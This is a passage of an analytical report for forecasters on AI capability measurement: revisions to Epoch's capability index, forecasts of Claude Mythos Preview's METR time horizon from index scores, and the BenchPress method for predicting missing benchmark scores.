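| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 148 | +1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 147 | +0.1 |

Four of the six scores rose, and the other two were unchanged to within rounding. The average change is +0.9. All the November scores fall inside the September intervals, though GPT-5.2's is barely inside.

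These changes reflect everything that happened between the two dates, not only the new method. The general rise may have come from GPT-5, one of the anchors, whose scores are fixed. If GPT-5 now looks 0.9 points weaker relative to its neighbours, their scores have to rise because its own can't fall. The rise is larger for higher-scoring models because the distance between the anchors is also fixed. A model at 167 would rise to about 168.7.

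That would account for nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reported rise to 169 if it started at 167, and for a bit more than half if it started at 166. It can't fully explain the changes in the older models' scores, though. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were a quarter of a point apart in September and about two points apart in November. Shifting or stretching the scale can't widen the gap that much, so at least one of them must have new results, or old results that now count differently.

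Whatever caused the revision, a forecaster should compare GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 174 with its predecessor's reported November score of 169, not the September score. The gain is then 5 points instead of 8, and the forecasting rule's error falls from about 5 points to about 2.

### An earlier change of method

Epoch had changed its rules before. When the index launched, Epoch scored each setting of a model separately, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the upper anchor as GPT-5 at medium thinking effort. By December 2025 Epoch had switched to using a model's best result across settings, a change Aigazine reported.

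In an older Epoch AI table, GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 at medium effort. In September 2026, it scored 145.9 with no setting named. Some of that rise probably comes from counting results at high effort. But GPT-5 nano also rose, from 138.8 to 141.1, even though its older score was already for high effort, presumably its best setting. The new rule should have lowered nano's score slightly, because the anchor also got credit for its best results while its score stayed fixed at 150. Most of nano's rise must therefore have another cause.

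### Which revisions have a known cause

None of the revisions in the first table has a single proven cause. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the Bayesian method can be ruled out, which leaves new results, new benchmarks and the FrontierMath correction as possible causes. For GPT-6 Astra, the method is also a possible cause.

An outsider could largely work out how much each change moved the score, because Epoch publishes its code and the data behind its September analysis. They could start from an old table, add only the new results for GPT-5.5 Pro, and refit. They could then add the new benchmarks, then the corrected FrontierMath scores, and finally switch to the Bayesian fit, recording the score after each step. The size of each contribution would depend somewhat on the order of the steps because, for example, new results on a benchmark are more informative once its difficulty is well estimated. Running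 the steps in several orders would show how much this matters.

### Scoring GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch

Epoch reportedly scored GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch on 17 November, using only benchmarks it runs itself. That avoids the usual wait for outside leaderboards. It also avoids most of the problems with model cards, since OpenAI couldn't choose which results to include and Epoch could test the model the same way as earlier ones.

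The drawback is a narrow set of tests. Epoch runs 11 benchmarks, counting the two versions of FrontierMath as one. Four test maths, three involve games or puzzles, two cover software, one covers science and one covers factual knowledge. Results for tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, such as OSWorld and GDPval, all come from outside Epoch.

Several of the 11 tests are also now too easy. The best score of any model is 100% on the corrected FrontierMath tier 4 and 95% on Mystery Game Puzzles. GPQA Diamond and the two older maths tests are probably near their ceilings as well. That leaves perhaps half a dozen tests on which a model this good could score between 10% and 90%, and Epoch requires four such scores. Chess Puzzles, where the best score is 83%, is one of them.

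A first score from so few tests can be biased in a predictable direction. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on maths but not on software engineering. If its successor has the same profile, a first score based on twice as many maths tests as software tests would be too high, and results from outside leaderboards would later lower it. The saturated maths tests count for less, which reduces this bias.

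The score may already have changed slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are both listed at 174 elsewhere, but Epoch's pages of 23 November give 173 as the highest ECI of any model, so both must have been slightly lower that day. A drop from 173.6 to 173.4 would be enough to change the rounded score, so this is not yet evidence that the first score was too high.

### When an index changes its version

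Revisions of a point or two are small compared with the changes that occur when an index replaces its tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3, which came out within days of the model's launch. The score fell because the new version was harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on 9 September.

Harder tests don't have this effect on the ECI, because the fit allows for each test's difficulty. But changes to ECI scores are less visible than an eight-point drop under a new version number. Readers can easily mistake a two-point rise for progress when the table looks the same as last month's.

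Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 with maximum thinking effort. It scores 52 at medium effort and 43 at low, so the effort setting can matter more than the index version. A September forecast that Astra "will score at least 55" would have been right on version 4.1.1, wrong on version 4.3, and right again on the current page, but only at high effort or above.

### What a forecast question has to name

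Manifold's question about the highest ECI of 2026 handles part of this well by resolving to Epoch's figure for 31 December. But if the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may convert them back to the old scale or declare the question ambiguous.

Whether that has happened is debatable. The index now has many more than the 37 benchmarks described in the question, and it uses a new statistical method, but its anchors and basic formula are the same. Eli Lifland has the final say and could defend either decision, so traders are forecasting his judgement as well as Epoch's number. He may also adjust a score if there is evidence that a model had seen the test answers, and he may count a model released in 2026 but scored later.

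The question's ranges are five points wide, and the one from 170 to 175 includes 170.0 but not 175.0. The top two models are at 173 or 174, so an upward revision as large as Opus 4.5's two points could move either of them into the next range without any new release. Rounding could also cause a dispute, because a score of 174.6 belongs in the lower range but would appear as 175 on Epoch's model pages.

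A question about a single model needs more detail than "What will GPT-6.2 Astra's ECI be?" A better version would ask for the score, to one decimal place, in Epoch's downloadable table on 31 December 2026. If Epoch changed its method before then, the question would be settled using the last table from before the change. Somebody has to save that table, because Epoch's pages show the current scores.

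Asking for the gap between two models' scores in the same table avoids most of the problems with the anchors. The gap can still change when only one model's score is revised, as happened with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Numbered versions would make such questions easier to write. The *Changelog* (2026) of NCRI, another capability index, distinguishes a change of scale, after which old scores can still be converted, from a refit, after which they can't. Version 15.2 was a refit, so the *Changelog* forbids putting its scores in the same table as earlier ones and tells anyone with an older score to place the model again. Epoch's score pages have no version number, so a forecaster has to record the date of the table instead.

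## From Mythos Preview's card to its METR time horizon

Some forecasters use an index score to predict a result on a test outside the index. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview did not include a time horizon from METR, which published one a month later. Before then, three outside forecasts based on the card put the model's 50% time horizon at about 16, 40 and 87 hours.

### How METR gets a time horizon

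METR gives an AI agent a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It usually measures a task's length by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

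METR then fits a curve to the agent's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / H)^β)

H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals H / 4^(1/β), so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

Measured progress can depend heavily on which horizon is used. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12.0 hours, about twice GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours, but their 80% horizons are almost the same, at 70 and 66 minutes. Opus 4.6 succeeded more often on long tasks but was not much more reliable on short ones.

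### From an index score to hours

The usual forecast has two steps. The forecaster estimates the new model's index score from its card, then converts the score to a horizon with a line fitted to earlier models:

ln(horizon) = a + b × index score

Because of the logarithm, each extra index point multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and the horizon doubles every ln(2)/b points. In Ho and colleagues' version of this line, it doubles with every 4 to 5 points of the public ECI. On held-out models, their line accounted for about 85% of the variation in the log of the horizon (R² = 0.85).

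Donahue applied the method on the day Anthropic published the card, using his own index of developers' scores. His preferred line is fitted to 14 models released since September 2024 and has an R² of 0.977. When he left out each model in turn and predicted it from the others, the median error was 9%. On this line, the horizon doubles every 11 index points, and Mythos Preview's score of 186.6 gives a horizon of 16.4 hours.

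*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the AB Statistical Consulting blog, used Anthropic's own index instead. It fitted a line to values read from Anthropic's chart, with an R² above 0.99, and forecast time horizons of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7. After Anthropic's index values changed in late May, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* lowered these forecasts to 33.8 and 15.4 hours.

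The highest forecast, 87 hours, comes from a LessWrong essay that didn't fit a line. It assumed that the horizon normally doubles every three months. Anthropic's highest estimate of its acceleration was a factor of 4.28, which would shorten the doubling time to 0.7 months. Two months passed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, enough for 2.86 doublings at that pace, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to 87.

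### Where the factor of five comes from

To compare the forecasts, we can split each into a starting value for Opus 4.6 and the number of doublings from there to Mythos Preview. The values for the two fitted lines are calculated from the published data, but the consulting blog's are approximate because they depend on a chart reading.

| Forecast | Value for Opus 4.6 | Doublings to Mythos Preview | 50% horizon |
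|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue | 9.0 hours | 0.9 | 16.4 hours |
| Consulting blog, first version | about 12 hours | about 1.7 | 40.3 hours |
| LessWrong essay | 12 hours | 2.9 | 87 hours |

The first two rows differ mostly because they use different indexes, which give Mythos Preview different gains over Opus 4.6. The gain is 9.6 points on Donahue's index, equivalent to only about 3.4 points on the public ECI, and about 7 points on the chart in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card. The two forecasters used similar relationships between index points and time horizon. After Donahue's points are converted to ECI points, both lines need roughly 4 points per doubling of the time horizon.

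The starting value explains the rest. METR measured a time horizon of 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6, but Donahue's line puts it at 9.0 hours. If Mythos Preview had exceeded the line by the same proportion, its horizon would have been 22 hours. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.6 specifically for autonomous work, in which case its successor might well exceed the line too.

The public ECI gives a forecast close to Donahue's. Nine of the models in his table also have public scores quoted in earlier sections. On a line fitted to those nine, the time horizon doubles every 4.5 ECI points, so the outside estimates of 160.35 and 161 for Mythos Preview give forecasts of 18 and 20 hours.

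The essay's estimate of 87 hours depends on the 4.28 ratio, which is too high to match the 8-point gain the author read from the chart. At Anthropic's old pace, 8 points take six months, or two doublings, which gives 49 hours. The author noticed the mismatch and suspected that the chart reading was wrong. Anthropic's lowest slope ratio, 1.86, would give 28 hours by the same method.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed normal doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original plot at four months. With four months instead of three, the essay's method gives a time horizon of 53 hours even at the highest slope ratio.

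Its starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Applying the same 2.86 doublings to those limits gives a range of about 36 to 480 hours. The fitted lines depend less on this measurement, but it still affects them because Opus 4.6 is the last point before the extrapolation.

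### Why the close fits disagreed

An R² of 0.98 or 0.99 is weaker evidence for a forecast than it looks, because it only measures how well the line fits models that METR has already tested. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the new model's index score, which was the main source of disagreement. Index scores and time horizons have both risen steadily for years, so almost any reasonable index will fit past results well.

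The fit also can't be used to tell which curve is right. Donahue fitted six curves to all 19 models with both an index score and a METR result.

| Curve | R² | Median held-out error | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.906 | 17% | 10.1 hours |
| Straight line | 0.946 | 22% | 15.9 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 32% | 27.1 hours |
| Sigmoid | 0.970 | 26% | 11.8 hours |
| Two joined lines | 0.972 | 18% | 16.8 hours |
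| Cubic | 0.978 | 23% | 7.7 hours |

The cubic fits the old data best but gives the least believable forecast, which is well below METR's measurement for Opus 4.6, a weaker model. The cubic is flexible enough to follow the bends in that data, but it turns downwards beyond the last model. The power law has the worst fit but the smallest held-out error.

Held-out error is a better guide to forecast accuracy than R², but most of the models Donahue left out had index scores between those of other models. Opus 4.6 has the highest score of the 14 recent models, so predicting its time horizon requires extrapolation. A line fitted to the other 13 predicts 8.3 hours, 31% below METR's figure, even though the extrapolation is only 3 index points. Mythos Preview scores almost 10 points higher than Opus 4.6, so forecasting its time horizon requires a longer extrapolation.

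Even if the straight line is correct, the scatter of the 14 models around it implies a 90% prediction interval of about 11.5 to 23 hours. This assumes that Mythos Preview's index score is exact, but that score is based on few results. If Anthropic's self-reported scores are inflated, the forecast is too.

Donahue also predicted the horizon from each of six benchmarks separately instead of from the index, but this didn't help. The forecasts ranged from 5.4 hours (GPQA Diamond) to 18.1 hours (Humanity's Last Exam), with a median of 10.5. Mythos Preview scored higher on all six benchmarks than any model used in the fits, so every forecast was an extrapolation. GPQA Diamond was also nearly saturated, and the fit for BrowseComp, a web-research test, had an R² of 0.968 but used only four models.

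The relation between a model's capability and the log of its time horizon may not be linear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the log of human time. It finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises nearly in line with log time elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

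A line fitted to models that passed through the easy stretch could therefore predict too many hours per index point for later models. Donahue's data fit this explanation. Claude's horizon grew by about 10% per index point from Claude 3 Opus to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 7% per point from there to Opus 4.5. These are only three models, but the slowdown is a reason to put more trust in lines fitted to recent models.

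An index also averages over skills that METR doesn't test. Meta's Muse Spark has almost the same score as Opus 4.5 on Donahue's index, so his line predicts about 5 hours for both. But Muse Spark gets much of its score from images and health questions and is weaker at agentic work, so its real horizon could easily be shorter.

### METR's result

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours) and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

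The 50% result rules out few of the forecasts above. METR's interval excludes the 87 hours from LessWrong at the high end, and the cubic's 7.7 hours and GPQA Diamond's 5.4 at the low end, but it includes 16.4, 33.8 and 40.3 hours. Donahue's 16.4 hours is closest to the published 16, but METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, so the match is weak evidence of his accuracy.

The longest task in METR's suite takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. If Mythos Preview's success rate fell with task length as quickly as GPT-5.2's, it would complete about 50% of 16-hour tasks with a horizon of 16.4 hours, 68% with a horizon of 40.3 hours and 80% with a horizon of 87 hours. With only ten tasks of that length, chance would typically shift the success rate by around 15 percentage points, nearly as much as the 18-point gap between the first two forecasts. Repeating each task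 only partly reduces this error, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on many of them.

The 80% horizon is a better test because METR has many tasks of around three hours.

| Forecast | 80% horizon | Forecast divided by result |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue, straight line | 2.7 hours | 0.87 |
| Consulting blog, first version | 5.5 hours | 1.8 |
| Consulting blog, revised | 4.6 hours | 1.5 |

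Donahue's forecast was 13% too low, which is very good for an extrapolation of this size. Some of that accuracy was luck, since a quadratic fitted to the same 14 models would have given an 80% forecast of 1.4 hours, less than half the result. At 50%, the line and the quadratic gave nearly the same forecast, 16.4 and 16.1 hours. Donahue had warned that the 80% figure was only a rough indication.

The consultant's revised forecast of 4.6 hours came after METR's result, so only the earlier forecast of 5.5 hours was a real prediction. The revision was based on Anthropic's new index values, not on METR's result.

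The 80% result also gives a rough idea of the 50% horizon, which METR couldn't measure. For the seven most capable models in Donahue's table, the 50% horizon is between 4 and 10 times the 80% horizon. Multiplying the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes by those ratios gives about 13 to 32 hours. A 50% horizon of 40.3 hours would mean a ratio of 13, and 87 hours a ratio of 28, so both look too high for the version METR tested.

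*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a later essay from November 2026, puts Mythos Preview's 80% figure at 4 hours and doesn't explain why this differs from METR's. If 4 hours were right, Donahue's forecast would be about a third too low and the consultant's revised forecast only 15% too high.

### Was it the same model?

The consultant replied that METR had tested a different version of the model from the one in the forecast. METR's version dated from February or March, while Anthropic's index score was for the version it launched on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, and the consultant thought a similar gap in software engineering was plausible.

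The objection is fair, but the gap between the two versions would have to be fairly large for the forecast to be right. On the consultant's revised line, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes corresponds to an index score about 2.2 points below the launch version's. That is half of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7, and about two months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. The first forecast, of 5.5 hours, would require a gap of about 3.4 points. Either gap is possible, because late training can improve a model quickly, but the cybersecurity results can't show how large the gap was on METR's tasks.

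Donahue's forecast also used scores from the launch card. If the launch version had an 80% horizon of 4.6 hours, his forecast of 2.7 hours would be about 40% too low instead of 13%, and the consultant's forecast would be more accurate.

However, uncertainty in the index score could explain the consultant's miss without any difference between versions. Applying the revised line to Anthropic's later interval for the launch version's score gives a range of about 3 to 9 hours for the 80% time horizon, which was forecast at 4.6 hours, and about 20 to 70 hours for the 50% horizon, which was forecast at 33.8 hours. METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is just inside the first range. Both posts gave single numbers, which made the forecasts look more precise than the index could support.

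### Later METR results

The simplest way to settle the dispute would be to run the launch version on METR's existing tasks and compare the 80% horizons. METR doesn't seem to have published such a test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on data read on 6 October, gives 8 May as the date of the last logged update to METR's results page.

Checking the 50% forecasts requires longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, came out on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that it includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. But the update covers public models, and Mythos Preview isn't public, so it probably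 doesn't settle the launch version's time horizon.

A result from the new tasks wouldn't be directly comparable with the April forecasts. Those forecasts use fitted lines to convert index scores into horizons on the old suite, and the same model can have a different horizon on a different mix of tasks. METR would have to run older models on the new tasks before anyone could refit the lines. When METR (2026) last enlarged the suite, in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring, but those intervals were wide.

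Forecasters have extended the method to newer models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a chart by Benjamin Todd that uses Anthropic's index to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best current models. The essay contrasts index-based forecasts with company data on real research tasks, from which it estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after the essay's own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. The index-based figures at 80% success are 33 and 41 times as long.

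The company figures measure something different from METR's result, so that gap doesn't show that the forecasts of METR's result are wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people timed on them start with little context, so an expert in the field might finish the same task much faster. A forecaster could predict METR's number exactly and still badly overestimate how much work the model can do unaided inside a company.

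## Filling the gaps in a model card: BenchPress

Model cards often omit the benchmark a forecaster cares about, but the scores they list can help predict the missing score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, provides the most systematic test of this. Its program, BenchPress, predicts all of a model's missing scores from whichever ones are available.

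### Two numbers per model

As of May 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They had dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, but still only 23.3% of the cells in this table have a score. Where sources disagreed, they preferred the developer's announcement and ranked independent leaderboards last. BenchPress therefore leans towards predicting the score a developer would report rather than the one Epoch would use.

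BenchPress first converts each percentage score with the logit, ln(score / (100 − score)), which straightens the S-shaped curve. It describes each model with two numbers, one for general ability and one for a lean towards some kinds of task, whereas the ECI uses only one number. A table that can be computed from two numbers per model and two per benchmark has rank 2, and filling the gaps in such a table is called matrix completion.

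This example uses invented numbers. Suppose three benchmarks follow the rule

logit of score = level + ability + weight × lean

| Invented benchmark | Level | Weight on lean |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0 | +1 |
| Coding | 0 | −1 |
| Web research | −1 | −0.5 |

A new model's card lists 88% for maths and 73% for coding, but no score for web research. The logits of the two scores are about 2 and 1, so ability plus lean is 2 and ability minus lean is 1, which makes ability 1.5 and lean 0.5. For web research, the rule gives −1 + 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which converts to a score of 56%. Ignoring the lean would give 62%.

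The levels and weights aren't known in advance, so BenchPress has to estimate them. It fits the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then fits the benchmarks' numbers while holding the models' fixed, and repeats. It also starts from each model's average standardised score and applies the rank-2 part as a correction, so it uses three numbers per model, the average and two from the correction.

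Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores. They also found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table without gaps, but those parts are small. The part with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks and only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two factors were bound to explain much of the variation.

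Studies of other score tables also found that a few factors matter most, but they differ on how many. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues) found a small number of factors behind the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) needed eight to explain 90% of the variance in a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks. Rank 2 may be the most detail that BenchPress's sparse table can support.

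### How large the errors are

To measure the error, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the remaining data, and repeated this with different random choices. They also gave GPT-5.5 the same task, showing it the model's remaining scores and the results of five similar models.

| Predictor | Median error |
|---|---|
| Each benchmark's average | 10.0 points |
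| GPT-5.5, without names | 4.7 points |
| BenchPress | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5.5, with the names of models and benchmarks | 3.5 points |

GPT-5.5 did best when it could see the names, but the experiment can't show how much of that came from remembering published scores and how much from knowing which benchmarks resemble each other. Only the second would help predict a score that nobody has published yet.

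These errors are medians, so half of the predictions miss by more, and a few very large misses hardly affect them. BenchPress's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either way. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same median error, 11.3 points either way would cover 90% of them.

Some of the error would remain with any method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different test software can change it by more than 5. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 4.6 points corresponds to about 0.9 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 2.3 on WeirdML.

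When they repeated the test in August 2026 on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. In both tests they hid only scores that somebody had published, a limitation that more data can't fix. A developer may have left a score out of a card because it was poor, in which case BenchPress's prediction would tend to be too high.

### Which five benchmarks to run

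Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the benchmarks that best predict a new model's other scores when someone can run only a few. They built up the set one benchmark at a time, always adding the one that reduced the error most.

| Set | Benchmarks | Reported median error |
|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 points |
| Cheap benchmarks only | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 points |

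The cheap set is nearly the best possible on this table. The best of all 53,130 sets of five from the list of cheap benchmarks lowered the error only to 4.47.

Both errors are too low for a new model because the researchers used the same table to choose the benchmarks and measure the error, a problem they warn about. They also count the five known scores as predictions with zero error. Those scores could make up as much as 16% of the total. If the real errors follow a bell curve, leaving out the known scores would raise the medians to at most about 5.0 and 5.8.

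Codeforces may have been picked partly because of its units. Its programming-contest ratings run into the thousands, so even a small percentage error amounts to many points, and running the test removes that error. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos minimised percentage errors instead, Codeforces wasn't among the first ten picks.

Smola ran a stricter test by choosing the benchmarks without using the models whose scores he would later predict. The method he recommends, facility location, picks benchmarks so that every other benchmark correlates strongly with at least one of them. If a suite has three similar chemistry tests, the method picks one to represent all three. A test unlike any other is a poor choice because its score doesn't help predict scores on the other tests.

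Smola measures accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

| Table of scores | Share filled | R², five chosen benchmarks | R², five random benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Text-embedding tests | 77% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 31% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Earlier BenchPress table | 34% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

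On the MMLU subjects, an R² of 0.92 means that the typical error is only 28% as large as it would be from guessing the average. On the BenchPress table, the typical error is 97% as large as from guessing the average, and none of Smola's selection methods was significantly better than picking benchmarks at random. One method's estimated correlations implied that it would explain 76% of the variation, but its predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average. Too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably.

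This result may not contradict BenchPress's, because the tests differ. Smola used an earlier table with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and a simpler prediction method without the logit. Large misses also affect R² heavily but barely change the median error, so BenchPress could have a median error of 5 points and still have a poor R².

Another result on the same earlier table suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to Smola's method. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested predictions for held-out models with up to 15 known scores each. Its new method had a root-mean-square error only 23% below that of a standard method, which did about as well as guessing the average. For a forecaster who would lose a lot from one large error, these results matter more than the medians.

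### How well the confidence estimates work

BenchPress also uses a small neural network to estimate the size of each prediction's error from how much different prediction methods disagree and how much relevant data the table has. Measures of relevant data include the number of scores for that model and benchmark, and how closely other models and benchmarks resemble them.

The ranking is useful because someone could accept the predictions with the lowest estimated risk and run the benchmarks for the rest. The 20% of predictions with the lowest risk had a median error of 1.8 points, and the 40% with the lowest risk had a median error of 2.5 points.

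To turn a risk score into a 90% interval, the researchers find the multiple of the score that would have covered 90% of the errors in the other rounds of the test. In a detailed check on 23 benchmarks with many scores, their 80% intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden results, which is almost perfect calibration. But the intervals were wide, with a median width of 32 points when a benchmark had five scores from other models and 23 points when it had twenty.

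The coverage check doesn't separate models by release date, so correct coverage on average doesn't guarantee correct coverage for new models. If 80% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time for nine older models and 35% of the time for one new model, average coverage would still be 80%.

A forecaster estimating an ECI shouldn't count the scores BenchPress fills in as extra results, because they mostly repeat the information in the scores it started from.

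### Did the test hide the newest models?

The main test hid half of GPT-5.5's scores but left the other half in the table, along with the scores of rival models released around the same time. A forecaster facing a new release has less information.

In a second, more realistic test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and predicted each one's scores using only earlier models and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

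The figure of 2.6 is far too low, because the revealed scores again count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the table, so with ten revealed, its median error can't be larger than the smallest of the eleven real errors.

| Model | Scores in the table | Median error, 1 revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
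| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

A typical model in this test has 34 scores. If the real errors follow a bell curve, removing the zeros raises the median error to about 6 points with five revealed scores and 4.6 with ten. This estimate fits reasonably well for the models with the most scores, whose results the zeros distort least.

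These are still good results for real releases. GPT-5 was among the world's strongest models when it came out. Its reported error was close to the median for all 27 models when five of its scores were known, though it was one of the hardest to predict from only one.

The test leaves out every model released after GPT-5.1, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos explain that predictions for the latest releases would have used almost the full table, so the test wouldn't have been "meaningfully historical". But a forecaster today also has almost the full table, so those releases would have been the most relevant to test.

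They did once remove the 17 newest models together and predict each one's remaining scores from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 still worked best on the logit scale. But this experiment used a simpler completion method and tested the choice of rank, so it doesn't measure BenchPress's error on those models.

The researchers found that predictions get worse when the table has no close peers of the target model, or when the models in it are much older than the target. They concede that a method based on scaling trends is a better choice if the table has no model of comparable strength.

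### When the new model is better than all the others

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested that situation on a related problem, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark after running only 50 of its questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each.

In one version, they fitted the methods on a random 75% of the models and predicted the rest. This is interpolation, because the predicted models resemble the ones used for fitting. In the other, they fitted the methods on the weakest half of the models and predicted the top 30%, which is extrapolation. The errors here are means.

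| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 points | 14.9 points |
| Prediction corrected with the 50 answers | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The plain average is equally accurate in both cases because it doesn't use the other models. Regression learns how the older models' answers to those 50 questions relate to their overall scores, and that relationship changes for much stronger models. Even with 200 questions, regression misses by 11.1 points in extrapolation, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

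The exact figures don't apply to BenchPress, which predicts whole benchmarks from other benchmarks. The gap between the weakest half and the top 30% is also larger than the usual gap between one frontier model and the next. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression on models below 80% accuracy. It beat the plain average for new models similar to those, but its predictions got worse as the new models became more accurate. BenchPress's result for GPT-5 also suggests that the usual improvement from one model to the next doesn't triple the error.

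The underlying warning still applies, because BenchPress also relies on patterns among earlier models. It is most serious for hard benchmarks on which all of those models scored near zero. BenchPress is most likely to miss by a wide margin when scores jump as they did on FrontierMath's tier 4, from below 10% for Opus 4.5 to 88% for Fable 5.

BenchPress also lacks the correction that worked best for Zhang and colleagues. Their method uses older models to predict the new model's answer to every question, measures its error on the 50 questions the new model has answered, and adjusts the predicted total accordingly. This requires some of the new model's answers on the benchmark, and BenchPress has none if nobody has run the benchmark on that model.

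Once a model is public, a forecaster can get those answers. Estimating the score from 50 random questions on the missing benchmark gives an average error of 4 to 5 points. That is about as accurate as BenchPress on a typical model, and probably much more accurate on one far ahead of its predecessors. Before release, outsiders usually can't run any questions, so the prediction depends on the card and on how closely the new model resembles earlier ones.
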